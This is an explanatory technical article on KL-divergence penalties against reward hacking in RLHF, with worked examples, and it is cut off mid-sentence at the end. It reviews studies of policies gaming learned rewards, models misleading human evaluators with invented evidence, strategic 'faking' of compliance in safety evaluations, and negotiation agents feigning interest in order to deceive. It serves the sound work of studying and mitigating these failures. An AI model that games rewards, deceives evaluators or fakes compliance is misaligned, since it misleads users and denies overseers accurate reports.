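# KL regularisation against reward hacking in RLHF, and how the action space changes the need for it

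## Policies, proxy rewards, reference models and action spaces

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers collect comparisons between responses, fit a second model to predict which response a person would prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score well on that prediction. The score only approximates what people want. It is fairly reliable for text similar to what people compared and much less reliable for other text, so hard optimisation can produce bad responses that score highly. The usual precaution is a penalty that grows as the model diverges from a fixed earlier version of itself, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This KL penalty became standard for models that write free text. A model that can only pick from a short list of actions has far fewer ways to go wrong,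 but it still has some, and this changes the case for the penalty.

### RLHF in three steps

Suppose a customer writes to an airline's chat assistant that she holds a basic-economy ticket for Thursday and would like to fly on Friday instead. The airline does not allow changes to these tickets. Here are three possible responses:

- A: "Basic-economy tickets cannot be changed."
- B: "Changes are not permitted for basic-economy tickets."
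- C: "Of course, plans change! Just open the app and pick any Friday flight, free of charge."

A and B are true but a little curt, while C is friendly but false. The wording of A and B comes from *ActionOPD* (Yuan, Yi and colleagues, 2026).

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the standard pipeline, which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which doesn't ensure that it will answer a customer. So about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts. For the airline prompt, a contractor might write something like A, and training then raises the probability of each token of A given the tokens before it. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that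 the model reads and writes. The resulting model is called the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model.

Next comes the reward model. Contractors saw between four and nine responses to the same prompt and ranked them; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The team collected such rankings for 33,000 prompts. The reward model is itself a language model, with its final layer replaced so that it outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Training fits these numbers to the comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

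$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If C scores two points above A, the predicted probability that a labeller picks C is $\sigma(2)\approx 0.88$. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labeller's choice, which is 0.13 if she picked C and 2.13 if she picked A. A labeller who does not know the fare rules may well pick C by mistake, and training on her choice then raises C's score relative to A's.

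In a cross-validation test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models matched the preferences of labellers from their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labellers from a held-out group 69.6% of the time. Much of the error comes from human disagreement, since the training labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. But most of the comparisons were between outputs of supervised models, so we can infer little from these figures about the reward models' accuracy on text that a supervised model would rarely write.

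The last step is reinforcement learning, in which a policy is a function that assigns each state a probability distribution over actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats the language model as the policy, the prompt as the state and the whole completion as the action, with one score covering all of the completion's tokens. In the usual set-up, the completion does not determine the next prompt, so each episode is a single decision and the task is a bandit problem. InstructGPT's policy started as a copy of the SFT model. It generated responses to 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels. The reward model scored the responses, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm adjusted the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable.

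The InstructGPT team used a frozen copy of the SFT model as the reference model. At each token they subtracted a KL penalty for departing from it, so that training maximised the reward model's score minus a coefficient, beta, times the KL divergence. They said the penalty was meant to mitigate over-optimisation of the reward model. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time.

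### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

Training maximises the proxy reward and has no access to the true reward, which is what the designers care about. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) formalises this with one reward function for the goal and another for the updates. The proxy can be a learned reward model, a second language model acting as judge, or a verifiable reward, meaning an automatic check such as a test suite or a known solution. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats all of these as lossy summaries of the designers' purpose. Human comparisons reduce many considerations to one number, an AI judge has its own biases, and a check of the final answer doesn't cover how the model reached it.

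A lossy summary need not be a dangerous one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account of when it is. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

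In the airline example, the proxy scores are 0 for A and 2 for C, and the true rewards are 1 for A and −1 for C. A policy that answers A in 999 cases out of 1,000 and C otherwise averages a proxy reward of 0.002 and a true reward of 0.998. A policy that answers A and C equally often averages a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The proxy and the true reward therefore rank these policies in opposite orders. Reward hacking occurs when training moves from the first policy to the second.

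Whether a proxy reward is hackable depends on the set of policies considered. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that may clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and omits the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, but becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. Cleaning the attic alone earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen with probability 0.9, and otherwise nothing, earns a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.8, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

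They prove more generally that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may randomise), every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one is constant. For a finite set of policies, a non-trivial unhackable pair always exists. Language models are stochastic policies, so an imperfect reward model is hackable almost by definition.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the definition covers any pair of policies, including pairs that no training run would ever move between. Skalse and colleagues themselves call it conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, and counts a policy as reward hacking when optimising a correlated proxy has left its true reward below that of the base. Distance from the reference model matters because the theorem doesn't establish how far a particular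 run will move, or in which direction.

### KL divergence from the reference model

For a policy $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ answering the same prompt, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The KL divergence measures how much more probable the policy's outputs are, on average, under the policy than under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In practice, one samples responses from the policy, computes their log-probabilities under both models and subtracts, as Lambert shows in a few lines of code in *Lecture 10*.

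Let the reference model be the airline policy that answers A with probability 0.999 and C with probability 0.001, and let the trained policy answer each with probability 0.5. With natural logarithms,

$$0.5\,\log\frac{0.5}{0.999} + 0.5\,\log\frac{0.5}{0.001} \approx -0.35 + 3.11 = 2.76.$$

Nearly all of this comes from response C, which the policy now gives and the reference almost never gave. With beta at 0.5, the KL penalty would be 1.38, more than the proxy reward of about 1 gained by the change. With beta at 0.1, the penalty would be 0.28, so the change would still produce a net gain.

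KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, which is one reason why it is not a distance in the strict sense. With the reference first, the same pair gives 0.69 instead of 2.76. Putting the policy first penalises new behaviour heavily and abandoned behaviour lightly. If the reference split its answers evenly between A and B, and the policy dropped B altogether, the divergence would be only $\log 2$, or 0.69. But if the policy adds a response that the reference gives with probability close to zero, the divergence can grow without limit. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) states that, in the limiting case, the divergence is finite only if the policy gives zero probability wherever the reference does. Supervised fine-tuning works in the opposite direction. Its samples come from the data, so the model is penalised heavily for failing to cover something that the data contain.

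The KL divergence does not depend on the quality of the responses. If the response to which the SFT model gave probability 0.001 had been excellent, moving half the probability onto it would have produced the same divergence of 2.76. The penalty therefore protects the true reward only to the extent that the proxy is less reliable far from the reference model than near it.

### The action space at three levels

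The sum in the formula runs over outputs, and what counts as one output is a choice. A policy's action space is the set of things it can output or do at a decision. For a language model, each action can be defined as a token, a response or a semantic action.

A language model chooses one token at a time, and each choice can be treated as an action drawn from the vocabulary. The whole response can also be treated as a single action, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves that the KL divergence between two models' whole responses equals the sum, over positions, of the expected divergence between their next-token distributions, with the preceding text drawn from the policy. A team can therefore apply the penalty token by token, as with InstructGPT, and still control drift at the level of the response.

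Responses A and B are different texts that tell the customer the same thing. Yuan and colleagues call what they share a semantic action: for a tool call, the tool and its arguments; for a message, its intent and information. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, use the term for operations that software executes on the model's behalf, such as a click or a database query, and define the probability of a semantic action as the sum over all outputs that decode to it:

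$$\Pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{y \,\text{decodes to}\, a} \pi(y \mid s).$$

If responses A and B both state the rule, a policy that writes A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.2 states the rule with probability at least 0.5. Swapping the two probabilities in training would change the policy over responses but not the policy over semantic actions. A KL penalty on responses would still penalise the swap, because it applies to the wording as well as the choice of semantic action.

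Free-form output allows any sequence of tokens. A constrained action space allows only a limited set of options: a menu, a list of items to recommend, or a vocabulary with most tokens masked out. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) describes an intermediate case, common for deployed agents, in which a grammar determines which tokens may come next, so that every output is a well-formed command. A command with a free-text field, such as an email body, is still largely free-form. At the strict end, Mu and colleagues trained a small model on web-browsing tasks with the complete menu in each prompt and one token per action. In that setup, the next-token distribution is the policy over semantic actions, and the three levels coincide.

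With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{100}$, or about $10^{470}$, possible sequences of 100 tokens, whereas a menu of ten options allows only ten responses. InstructGPT's labellers ranked at most nine responses to a prompt. Nine judgements would cover all but one option on the menu, but even a billion would leave practically all of the free-form space untested. The great majority of those sequences are gibberish, to which an SFT model gives almost no probability. Because the SFT model concentrates its probability on the rest, it is useful as a reference model for marking where the reward model's scores have some evidence behind them.

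The count of ten holds for one prompt and one decision. Each new prompt adds ten pairs of prompt and option to judge, and an agent that makes ten such decisions in a row has $10^{10}$ possible paths. If the model also writes out its reasoning before choosing, its responses are still unrestricted and only its semantic actions are limited. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues also still applies to a short menu, because they prove it for environments with finitely many states and actions, and a policy can mix ten options in infinitely many proportions. If the airline replaced free text with ten buttons, and one of them offered a free change, a reward model that overrates friendly answers could still steer training towards that button.

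## Deciding whether a free-form policy needs a penalty

A KL penalty discourages responses that the reference model rarely gives, including good ones. Whether the penalty is worth this drawback depends on what goes wrong without it. Researchers have documented free-form policies whose text became unreadable, turned into a caricature of what labellers liked, or grew more convincing without becoming more correct. The best-known experiments on these failures date from 2017, 2020 and 2024 and used models that are now small or old, so later replication attempts matter as much as the originals.

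### Incoherent text

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, taught neural networks to bargain in English. Two agents see the same five to seven books, hats and balls. Each has its own hidden point values for the items, which total 10 for the whole collection. They exchange messages, then each states the agreed division. An agent's reward is the value of the items it receives, or zero if the two statements conflict. The researchers collected 5,808 such dialogues between people and trained a small recurrent network to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning, with each word as an action, to raise one agent's reward in negotiations with another copy of the network.

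When training updated both copies of the agent, they diverged from human language. Lewis and colleagues mention this in one sentence, with no samples or measurements, so we don't know how bad it was. The reward may explain the divergence. It depended only on the final division, so two copies that changed together could stop using English and still close deals. The designers wanted agents that people could talk to, but the proxy reward didn't measure this.

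As a remedy, the team froze the partner as a copy of the supervised model, so the agent had to stay intelligible to an imitation of a human negotiator. They also made one supervised update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. To check for drift, they measured perplexity on messages written by people (higher perplexity means worse prediction). It rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and the great majority of the agents' new sentences were fluent.

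Two years later, Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, still called incomprehensible output the main problem with treating every word as an action. They instead trained over a small set of learned, abstract actions. They also proposed recording each checkpoint's perplexity on human text and its task reward, then plotting the best reward that any checkpoint achieves within each perplexity limit. If high rewards appear only at high perplexities, the policy is gaining reward while its language gets worse, which the reward curve alone would not show.

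The negotiation agents also showed that a policy can write fluent text while getting worse at negotiating with people. Against the simulated partner, reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10. Against people, the average fell from 4.7 to 4.3 because fewer negotiations ended in a deal (67.3%, down from 76.5%). Lewis and colleagues found that their reward-driven agents often rephrased the same demand turn after turn, which perplexity does little to detect. This tactic worked better on the simulated partner than on people, who walked away.

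### Over-optimised summaries

In the negotiation game, the reward was an exact count of points. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) instead used a learned reward model to train policies with 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They included a KL penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

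"Learning to summarize from human feedback" tested how much optimisation a reward model could withstand by training policies with different values of beta against an early version of its reward model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As the KL divergence grew further, the labellers' preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two became anti-correlated, so a higher score indicated a worse summary.

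Stiennon and colleagues print samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 from the reference model. Over 48 tokens, this is about five per token, so a typical token was around 150 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wants to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a saved password and a roommate's rent use the same odd vocabulary, include the phrase "negatively effecting", and end with pleas for help. They note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts. A developer could spot this failure by reading ten samples side by side, because the same phrases recur across unrelated prompts while the proxy reward looks excellent.

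More recent models show the same divergence. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, used models of seven or eight billion parameters on the same Reddit data and on general dialogue. They write that the proxy reward usually keeps rising during training, while real quality improves only at the start. The hacked responses are well formed but padded, overcautious or only loosely related to the prompt.

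Their results also allow an indirect test of the penalty, because they compared several versions of Llama3-8B with a common opponent, a policy trained with their own regulariser. On prompts about helpfulness, with GPT-4 as the judge, the opponent beat the SFT model in 72% of comparisons, the policy trained without a penalty in 76%, and the policy trained with a KL penalty in 59%. Training without a penalty had apparently made the model slightly worse, while training with one improved it. Two other sets of dialogue prompts gave the same order. On summaries, the figures were 81%, 66% and 57%, so training helped even without a penalty, but helped more with one. GPT-4's verdicts are themselves a proxy, but the penalised policy lost least often in all four tests, which is a reasonable argument for using some penalty with a learned reward.

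### Convincing falsehoods

A careful reader can at least notice garbled or padded text. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training could produce errors that readers miss. In their question-answering task, a model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The reward model was trained on human judgements of such arguments in one version and on general chat preferences in another. In their programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated how the human evaluators checked code. The base models were Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B.

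The researchers then showed outputs from before and after RLHF to 35 readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 programmers, who had ten minutes per program. The evaluators did not know which model had produced an output. The table gives their error rates and, for problems that both models got wrong, how often they accepted a wrong output.

| Task and reward | Evaluator error, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
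|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Human approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. A developer who tracked only the proxy reward and human ratings would have seen both rise and concluded that training was working. The trained models' samples also looked better. Both question-answering models invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were relevant and consistent, while the original's were sometimes nonsensical. In one programming example, the trained model's solution passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test suite, compared with 58.3% for the original's. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, correctness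 rose and the model misled people far less often. They did not compare penalties of different strengths, so we can't tell from their experiment whether a larger beta would have helped.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and attributed much of the effect to bugs. The question-answering set-up cut the passages so short that, by their count, about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to find the correct answer. A policy that cannot learn to answer correctly can still raise its score by becoming more persuasive. When they reran the version with the general reward model, using Llama 3.1 and a more realistic set-up, the reward hacking disappeared. When they also fixed the bugs, RLHF appeared to improve correctness greatly. They tested only one of the three settings, and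 they do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Still, the error rates in the table are poor evidence of what a sound RLHF pipeline does.

Other recent results are mixed. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the rate at which a model made explicitly positive claims from 20.9% to 84.5% when the truth was unknown, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it was negative. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models were often more deceptive than base models in a housing scenario and in the Deal or No Deal game, where deception helps to win, but deceived up to 70% less in a cooperative conversation about nutrition.

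*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied "faking", in which a model appears to comply with a harmful request but gives a deliberately useless answer. Across six public checkpoints, those trained further on preference comparisons faked no more often than those with supervised fine-tuning alone. Six checkpoints could reveal only a large difference, and faking is a narrower behaviour than making unsupported claims. The most plausible reading of the evidence as a whole is that RLHF increases deception where deception raises the proxy reward and honest improvement is hard.

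### Why distance from the reference matters

The argument for a penalty starts with the reward model's training data, which is limited and consists mostly of responses that a supervised model wrote. Training the policy raises the probability of the responses that score highest, and where the reward model's errors are large, these are disproportionately responses that it overrates. As Wang and colleagues put it, strong optimisation pushes the policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. A penalty on divergence keeps most of the policy's outputs where the reward model has been tested.

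This argument predicts the rise and fall in Stiennon and colleagues' human ratings. But it concerns average errors, and some errors are present from the start. Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary with an edit that also shortened it, the reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Staying near the reference limits how far a policy can exploit such a bias but doesn't remove the bias.

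Closeness to the reference is also a poor measure of quality by itself. Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of summaries from a policy trained on human feedback and checked which one had the higher probability under the supervised model. That summary was the labellers' choice no more than half the time, while the reward models agreed with the labellers 62% of the time. The reward model was therefore the better measure, and the penalty serves to limit how far the policy optimises for it.

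Distance from the reference model does not fully determine how much reward hacking occurs. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* examined runs that periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. In theory, these runs should reach the same result as a single run with a weaker penalty. The learned rewards were similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with the replacements. The paper attributes this difference to the course of training rather than its end point.

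### What gibberish and falsehood cost

The argument says that bad outputs lie far from the reference, and whether they do can be worked out for each kind of failure. If training reaches the best possible trade-off between the reward and the penalty, the resulting policy $\pi^*$ is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the score. *GARDO* (2025), which applies the same idea to image generators, compares two outputs under this policy:

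$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

If a good and a bad response are equally probable under the reference policy, the proxy reward alone determines which becomes more probable. Otherwise, the bad response becomes more probable only if its proxy reward exceeds the good one's by more than beta times the logarithm of the ratio of the good response's reference probability to the bad one's.

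In the earlier airline assistant example, the truthful response A scores 0 and the false response C scores 2. We now add a string of gibberish that is $10^{30}$ times less probable than A under the reference model. The table shows the lead over A that each bad response would need.

| Bad response | Reference probability relative to A | Lead needed, beta = 0.5 | Lead needed, beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
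| Gibberish | $10^{-30}$ | 34.5 | 6.9 |
| C, when the reference rarely gives it | 1/999 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| C, when the reference often gives it | 1/4 | 0.7 | 0.14 |

To overtake A, gibberish would need an enormous scoring error at the larger beta and a sizeable one even at the smaller. C scores 2 higher than A. If the reference model rarely produces C, A stays ahead only at the larger beta. If it produces C a fifth of the time, C overtakes A at either setting. The penalty depends on an output's probability under the reference model, so it is large for gibberish but may be small for a fluent falsehood, because a model trained on human text already writes many of them.

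The figures in *Machine Bullshit* show how cheap. A formula that Mu and colleagues use for semantic actions splits the KL divergence over responses in two:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{responses}) = D_{\text{KL}}(\text{actions}) + \text{average } D_{\text{KL}}(\text{wording, given the action}).$$

If the two actions are "makes a positive claim" and "makes no positive claim", and the reference is the model before RLHF, then raising the rate of positive claims from 20.9% to 84.5% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.93, and raising it from 11.8% to 67.9% requires at least 0.86. The policy can reach these minimums by keeping the reference's wording for each kind of answer and changing its rates evenly across prompts. By comparison, the garbled summaries in Stiennon et al. had a KL divergence of 250. Any penalty loose enough to let a policy learn something useful would also allow the shift towards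 false claims.

A short falsehood can also incur little penalty, because the penalty adds up over tokens. Replacing "cannot" with "can" reverses the meaning of response A by changing one word. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes a related point about models that are rewarded when their final answer agrees with the majority of their own samples. Such a model can raise its reward with a relatively small KL penalty by shifting only the few tokens of the answer, whereas changing all of its reasoning would add to the penalty at every step. The paper's proof counts token positions, so it does not rule out a large penalty from a single, very improbable answer token.

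Some falsehoods are improbable under the reference model, however. Lewis and colleagues' agents learned to feign interest in worthless items so that they could concede them later. The researchers expected deceptive messages to be improbable under their supervised model, since the people in their data had mostly been honest. A KL penalty can therefore discourage some lies if the reference model was trained on honest examples. But Wen and colleagues' question-answering model already invented evidence before RLHF, so a penalty would have done little to discourage invention as such.

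### A checklist

Three questions help to decide whether a free-form policy needs a KL penalty, and whether a penalty will be enough.

1. *Who or what scores the output?* A learned reward model or an AI judge extrapolates on unfamiliar text, which is the strongest reason for a penalty. An automatic check of the answer has less need of one, but Wang and colleagues warn that it can reward guesses and invented reasoning. If hurried people provide the ratings, measure correctness separately, because approval can rise without it.

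2. *How much of the output affects the score?* The negotiation reward ignored wording, and the wording drifted. A penalty is well suited to this case. Mu and colleagues show that if the reward and everything that follows depend only on the semantic action, the best penalised policy keeps the reference's wording for each action, so preserving the language need not sacrifice any reward. If a few tokens determine the whole score, the penalty does much less to prevent a bad change in those tokens.

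3. *Are bad outputs rare under the reference?* Sample responses from the reference model before training and have someone with enough time, or access to the correct answers, mark the bad ones. If 300 samples contain none, the true rate is probably below 1%, and a penalty can help to keep it low. If a fifth are bad and the reward model prefers them, correct the reward or retrain the reference model first.

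## Setting the KL penalty

Using a KL penalty requires choosing beta, a way to estimate the divergence, and where in the training algorithm to apply the penalty. The formula for the best penalised policy shows what beta controls. The other two choices matter because some common implementations optimise a different objective from the one their developers write down.

### The objective and its optimum

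For a given prompt, training with a KL penalty maximises the expected proxy reward minus beta times the divergence:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This objective is older than RLHF for large language models. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques et al., 2017) used KL control to fine-tune sequence models conservatively, with rewards based on music theory. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-2, with a reward model trained on human comparisons. In the paper's style tasks, labellers judged only whether a continuation was, say, cheerful, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic as well as limit over-optimisation and preserve variety.

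The earlier comparison of gibberish with a fluent falsehood used the ratio of two responses under the best penalised policy. In full, with $Z$ as the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, that policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

To prove this, solve the definition of $\pi^*$ for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$, and substitute it into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

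$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The policy has no influence on $Z$, and the remaining divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

The solution depends on $r$ and $\beta$ only through the ratio $r/\beta$, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because dividing by $Z$ cancels it.

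### An exploit at three values of beta

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference gives a good answer with probability 0.6, a mediocre one with probability 0.3999, and an exploit, which is worthless but which the reward model scores highly, with probability 0.0001. The proxy rewards are 1, 0.5 and 10, respectively. At a beta of 1, the formula multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^1$, $e^{0.5}$ and $e^{10}$, which gives weights of 1.63, 0.66 and 2.20. Dividing each weight by their sum, 4.49, gives the policy's probabilities.

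| | Reference | Beta = 2 | Beta = 1 | Beta = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 60% | 65.2% | 36.3% | 0.01% |
| Mediocre answer | 39.99% | 33.8% | 14.7% | 0.002% |
| Exploit | 0.01% | 1.0% | 49.0% | 99.99% |
| Average proxy reward | 0.80 | 0.92 | 5.34 | 10.00 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.04 | 3.84 | 9.21 |

The exploit overtakes the good answer when their weights are equal:

$$0.0001\,e^{10/\beta} = 0.6\,e^{1/\beta} \;\Rightarrow\; e^{9/\beta} = 6000 \;\Rightarrow\; \beta = \frac{9}{\ln 6000} \approx 1.03.$$

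The change is abrupt because beta appears inside an exponential. The exploit is rare when beta is 2, but halving beta to 1 makes it half of all responses and raises the average proxy reward almost sixfold.

A well-chosen beta doesn't produce a good policy here either. As beta falls from a high value, the good answer first gains probability from the mediocre one and then loses it to the exploit. Its probability peaks at about 65.4%, when beta is near 1.76. If the developers corrected the exploit's score to 0, they could lower beta to 0.1 and get the good answer 99.6% of the time.

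The table describes the optimum, but a real run may stop well short of it. Training can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. If each response has a 0.0001 probability of containing an exploit, a run of 1,000 samples has about a 10% chance of including one, while the 2 million episodes that Ziegler and colleagues used would include about 200, even if training didn't raise the rate. A beta that looks safe in a short pilot run may therefore allow reward hacking in a longer one.

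### The reference model as a prior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the optimum as the result of updating a belief. The reference model is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the strength of the evidence for a response, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and $\beta$ is 1, $\pi^*$ is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Training with the penalty then amounts to variational inference, a search among the policies the network can represent for the one closest to the posterior.

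In the three-response example, the prior odds are 6,000 to 1 in favour of the good answer over the exploit. With beta at 1, the evidence from the reward model multiplies the exploit's odds by $e^9$, or about 8,100, so the posterior odds are 1.35 to 1 in favour of the exploit. Beta sets how much weight the reward has relative to the prior. The Bayesian reading assumes the reward is correct, so a mistaken reward still produces a mistaken posterior.

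Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain what goes wrong without a penalty. Maximising expected reward alone puts all the probability on the top-scoring response, or divides it among any that tie for the top score. They call this *distribution collapse* and distinguish it from reward hacking, because it would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration. In the example, an unpenalised policy always gives the exploit. If the exploit's score is corrected, the policy always gives the good answer in the same words.

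Whether this second outcome is a problem depends on the task. A story generator that writes only its best story is useless, but an airline assistant could reasonably give every customer the same correct sentence. Korbak and colleagues consider this objection for tasks such as translation and summarisation, and reply that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty and that the single most probable output is often poor. Their reasons show that variety can be useful, but not that every application needs it.

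They also argue that the penalty explains RLHF's success better than reward maximisation does. Reinforcement learning without it tends to degrade a model's text, while another method, which moves the model towards a target distribution without reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. But they concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as beta. It also does not explain why Bai and colleagues (2022) observed expected reward rising roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in RLHF runs, which means that doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the divergence.

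### Estimating the divergence from samples

Computing the divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so developers estimate it from the log-probabilities of sampled text. If $d = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - \log\pi(y)$ for a sampled token or response, the simplest estimate is $-d$, which is correct on average but noisy. It is negative whenever the sample is more probable under the reference than under the policy, although the true divergence is never negative.

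Schulman (2020) derives a better estimator in *Approximating KL Divergence*. For samples from the policy, the average of $e^d - 1$ is zero, because $\sum_y \pi(y)\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} = 1$. Adding this quantity to $-d$ leaves the average unchanged, and the errors of the two parts partly cancel. The result, $e^d - d - 1$, is also never negative. Developers call the simple estimate k1 and this one k3. Another estimator, k2, is $d^2/2$.

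Schulman tested all three on pairs of normal distributions. The table gives each estimator's standard deviation as a multiple of the true divergence, together with its bias. The last column comes from an analysis in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and applies when the samples come from the current policy.

| Estimator | True KL 0.005 | True KL 0.5 | Average gradient if added directly to the loss |
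|---|---|---|---|
| k1: $-d$ | 20, no bias | 2, no bias | Zero |
| k2: $d^2/2$ | 1.42, bias 0.2% | 1.73, bias 25% | Correct for the KL penalty |
| k3: $e^d - d - 1$ | 1.42, no bias | 1.7, no bias | Incorrect for the KL penalty |

At the smaller divergence, measuring the KL to within 10% (one standard error) takes about 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3, so k3 is better for monitoring.

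An unbiased estimate can still miss a rare exploit. The policy in the earlier table with beta at 2 has a true divergence of 0.042, but a batch of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing no exploit. In that case, k3 averages about 0.007 and k1 falls slightly below zero. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* also warns that the simple estimate has high variance and can be negative. It proposes a Rao–Blackwellised alternative, which replaces part of the random sampling with an exact average.

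The samples must also come from the policy that developers are measuring. Training systems often generate a large batch and then update the policy several times, so the later updates use text from a slightly older model. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 is still non-negative on text from any other source, but it no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction.

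The last column of the table matters more for preventing reward hacking. An estimator can have the right average value and still push the policy in the wrong direction when an algorithm differentiates it as part of the loss. The k1 estimator exerts no push on average. The average gradient that Yao and colleagues derive for k3 is the same as the one they derive for the divergence with the reference first, which penalises abandoned behaviour heavily and new behaviour lightly. For the three-response example, the best policy under that divergence is

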